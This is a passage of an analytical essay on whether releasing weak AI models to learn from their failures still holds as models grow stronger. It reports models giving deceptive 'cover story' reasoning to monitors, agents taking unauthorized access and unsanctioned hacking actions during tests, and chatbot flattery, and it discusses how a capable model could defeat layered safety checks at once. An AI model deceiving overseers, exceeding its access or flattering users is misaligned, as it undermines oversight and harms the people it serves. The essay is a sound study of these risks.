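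Evidence that models behave differently when they think people are watching would count for more, because a weak safeguard alone wouldn't cause that behavior. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or given deceptive "cover story" reasoning to satisfy human monitors. The claim comes from unnamed sources and lacks details, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens or in what circumstances.

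Whether small harms can be kept apart from catastrophe also depends on whether rare failures can be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from misalignment that pervades a model's behavior, and judges it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, undetected misalignment of the pervasive kind. A chatbot that fails people in crisis after a long conversation looks like an example of context-dependent misalignment.

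Rohan Subramani asked other researchers about such cases in a discussion published as RohanS (2026), *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* Subramani was about 90% confident that current AIs try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. Subramani thought that even if this stayed true of every future AI, misbehavior on the few remaining inputs would leave a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes instead from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals. A chatbot that is safe for nearly everyone and dangerous to a few is a small version of the failure that people should fear most if Subramani is right, but much less informative if Cotton-Barratt is.

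The AI agents of 2026 provide some evidence of a common cause. Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during several security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. ChatGPT's flattery also served a narrow target, the user's approval, at the user's expense. This supports a modest version of Soares's claim, that developers often get what they reward instead of what they want, but it doesn't show that the models have lasting aims of their own.

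In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and Anthropic's mixed diagnosis is compatible with that position. They write that people in AI safety have largely treated loss-of-control incidents as a crisis for alignment.

Someone can also fear future AI without drawing many conclusions from today's chatbots. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones.

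The chatbot record is also relevant to catastrophe as evidence about safeguards, whether or not models have aims. OpenAI had relied on protections that turned out to weaken in long conversations. This mattered less for catastrophe while OpenAI could argue that its models were too limited to cause one. By August 2026 the company couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, which made its record with distressed users more relevant.

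### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Under Christiano's formal definition, stakes are low when AI can do only limited damage before it is retrained, but he warned in the same post that a world could meet this condition and still be in great danger. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI is doing, he wrote, the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Retraining wouldn't help, because nobody would recognize the bad steps as bad.

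The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a superintelligent AI taking over the world's resources to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

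In another well-known decisive scenario, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI takes over Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof obtained with an unreleased version of Claude, and that the AI did not take over Earth's resources. This is only weak evidence against decisive risk, because Minsky's AI was much more powerful and had no other goal.

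Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and people riot. Nations absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The attack would be a disaster for any society, but it does more damage to this one because it has already lost much of its ability to recover.

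The danger of such a collapse depends on whether people repair damage as fast as AI causes it, which is the problem of correction time on the scale of a society. In a toy model, suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and each year AI lowers that capacity by 6 points while repairs restore 4. After 30 years the capacity is 100 − (30 × 2) = 40, so a shock of 50, which the society could once have survived, would destroy it. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the capacity would stay at 100.

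The suicides described in the lawsuits don't accumulate in this way. They are terrible losses, but they don't obviously weaken banks or power grids, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Sycophancy might matter more. If a billion people consult an assistant that tends to agree with them, many may become a little more certain of their beliefs and a little less likely to check them with anyone else, though few would be harmed enough to have grounds for complaint. This resembles the manipulation by personal assistants at the start of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but nobody has shown that chatbots affect whole societies in this way.

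Humans could also lose control gradually, without a final shock. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues this in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment. He expects people to hand decisions over to AI wherever this gets better results, and competition to push others to do the same, until humans have lost control. This could happen without anyone misusing AI or any model disobeying.

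One objection to accumulative risk is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from a local outbreak to disrupt the whole world. But the pandemic supports the objection at least as well, since societies survived it. Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor for warning signs. That research is sensible, but until it produces results, companies can't use it to judge whether one more release is safe.

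Defenders of release can reasonably reply that slow harms leave time to notice and correct them, so iterative deployment should handle them better than sudden disasters. But someone has to keep track of the total harm. Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate groups assess separate risks and damage builds up unnoticed in the gaps. California's single-incident clause creates one such gap. Kasirzadeh would have monitors in many sectors share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system, and would reserve central control for the development of the most advanced AI.

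Accumulated harm is also a problem for the catastrophic sense of "low stakes", which covers only the damage a single failure can do before someone corrects it. Every failure could count as low-stakes while the combined damage kept growing.

### How a release can raise the stakes

A chatbot that never harmed a user could still make the world more dangerous by starting a race among AI developers. A critic pressed Christiano on this in 2023, in the comments under his post about RLHF. The critic eventually agreed with him about the size of the investment but still disagreed about its effect.

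The critic guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI that year, including big technology companies' own spending. ChatGPT's supposed $10 billion would then be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment, but he was probably happy to agree on this broader definition. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

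The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, arguing that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. The critic worried most about more companies joining in. Microsoft and Google seemed less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and regulation might be much harder with both committed. Another commenter replied that giant companies often favor regulation because they can afford costs that cripple smaller rivals.

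Whether a few weeks matter depends on what people gained in return. Suppose that AGI would have arrived T weeks after ChatGPT's launch and that the release brought it s weeks closer. Suppose also that the lessons made each remaining week of safety work more productive by a fraction g. The release left people better prepared if

(T − s)(1 + g) > T, or equivalently g > s / (T − s).

If T is 260 weeks, or five years, productivity must rise by about 1.6% to make up for a loss of four weeks, Christiano's upper estimate, and by about 6.6% to make up for a loss of sixteen weeks, the critic's. A widely used chatbot that anyone can study may well have produced the smaller gain. The larger one is harder to achieve. But both sides were guessing, early in 2023, and the formula leaves out the critic's main worry, that the additional competitors would be careless.

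Mowshowitz calls ChatGPT's release a "starting gun" for a massive increase in AI use and spending. OpenAI had written that people judged the release differently depending on whether they expected AI to progress smoothly or in jumps. Mowshowitz objects that a race can start either way. Releases also set precedents, because it becomes harder for any one company to wait once everyone is used to launching models the moment they are ready.

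Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top" by showing that AI can be built responsibly. There is some evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 over possible critical hacking abilities.

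There is also evidence against him. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours of a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Marks, an AI researcher, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). If those are the usual reasons, one careful company at the front may not slow the others much.

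Acceleration is especially awkward for the argument that we should learn from AI while it is weak. Each release shortens the period of weakness that it was supposed to make more productive.

### Are models still weak?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could answer questions and write text, so it could do harm mainly through what people did after reading its answers. By 2026, AI systems were acting on computers themselves, and in July hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation hacked Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute separately documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In September, Sam Altman said in the Axios interview *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities"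 and "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

The risk of catastrophe may still have been low in mid-2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models in the summer of 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

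*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines that judgment for METR, which evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

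METR published a second review in November, which drew on much more internal data and looked at the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's October verdict is probably the best support for the claim that the catastrophic stakes were still low, but it weakens the rest of the argument, which was that developers would learn from weak models how to make strong ones safe. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic's models were safe more because of what they couldn't do than because of what developers had learned, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve. The verdict covers only Anthropic, though, and OpenAI may have done better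 or worse.

Both reviews also concern models that existed in July. Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests.

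Suppose an unreleased model found a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet, and its developer kept the method secret to protect the public. Secrecy would be a reasonable precaution, but it would also be a sign that the model was no longer weak. Public safety would then depend on the developer's discretion rather than on the model's limits.

A model can also be dangerous before release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own work and had no plans to release. In its Risk Report, Anthropic considered context-dependent misalignment less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use of its models than through the company's own use. A company therefore can't rely on the public to discover such dangers, and keeping a model private doesn't remove them.

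### Why a premise about 2022 gives no license now

In the same interview, Altman said that things had gone better than people expected and that OpenAI had risen to the challenge all along. Mowshowitz had already objected to this kind of reasoning in the critique of OpenAI's 2025 statement, arguing that AI is on an exponential curve and that people who wait for visible effects before responding will respond too late.

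The correction times for ChatGPT's failures show how a developer could learn something from every failure and still fall further behind each time. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage a flaw can do doubles every four months as companies release stronger models. If developers take five days to correct a flaw, that potential damage grows by about 3% before the fix arrives. If they take 17 months, as OpenAI did to first address weak safeguards in long conversations, it grows 19-fold. Even if it doubled only once a year, it would grow 2.7-fold in those 17 months.

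Mowshowitz also expects sudden changes after which old precautions stop working. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if safety training fails, testing or monitoring can still catch the problem. If there are five layers and each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts. But a model clever enough to get around one layer can probably get around the others. Mowshowitz would count the other four layers as at most one more chance to catch the problem, so all five would fail together at least once in 100 attempts. Experience with weaker models can't show which figure is closer, because those models weren't clever enough to defeat the layers together.

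This argument is compatible with some releases. Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment at the time, with proper precautions, but thought it could be great only if companies used it partly "to figure out when to stop".

The premise that failures are tolerable now applies only to particular models at a particular time. If it was true of ChatGPT in November 2022, it helped to justify releasing ChatGPT then. However well that release went, somebody would have to show that the premise is also true of a different model before using it to justify releasing that model in December 2026.

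The premise may still hold for many products. A small model that helps with homework can be as weak as anything from 2022. But for the strongest models, companies need evidence before release that their safeguards work. Altman seems to accept this. He told Axios that companies would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". The original argument was that companies would make that progress by releasing models, but they now have to make it before releasing the strongest ones.
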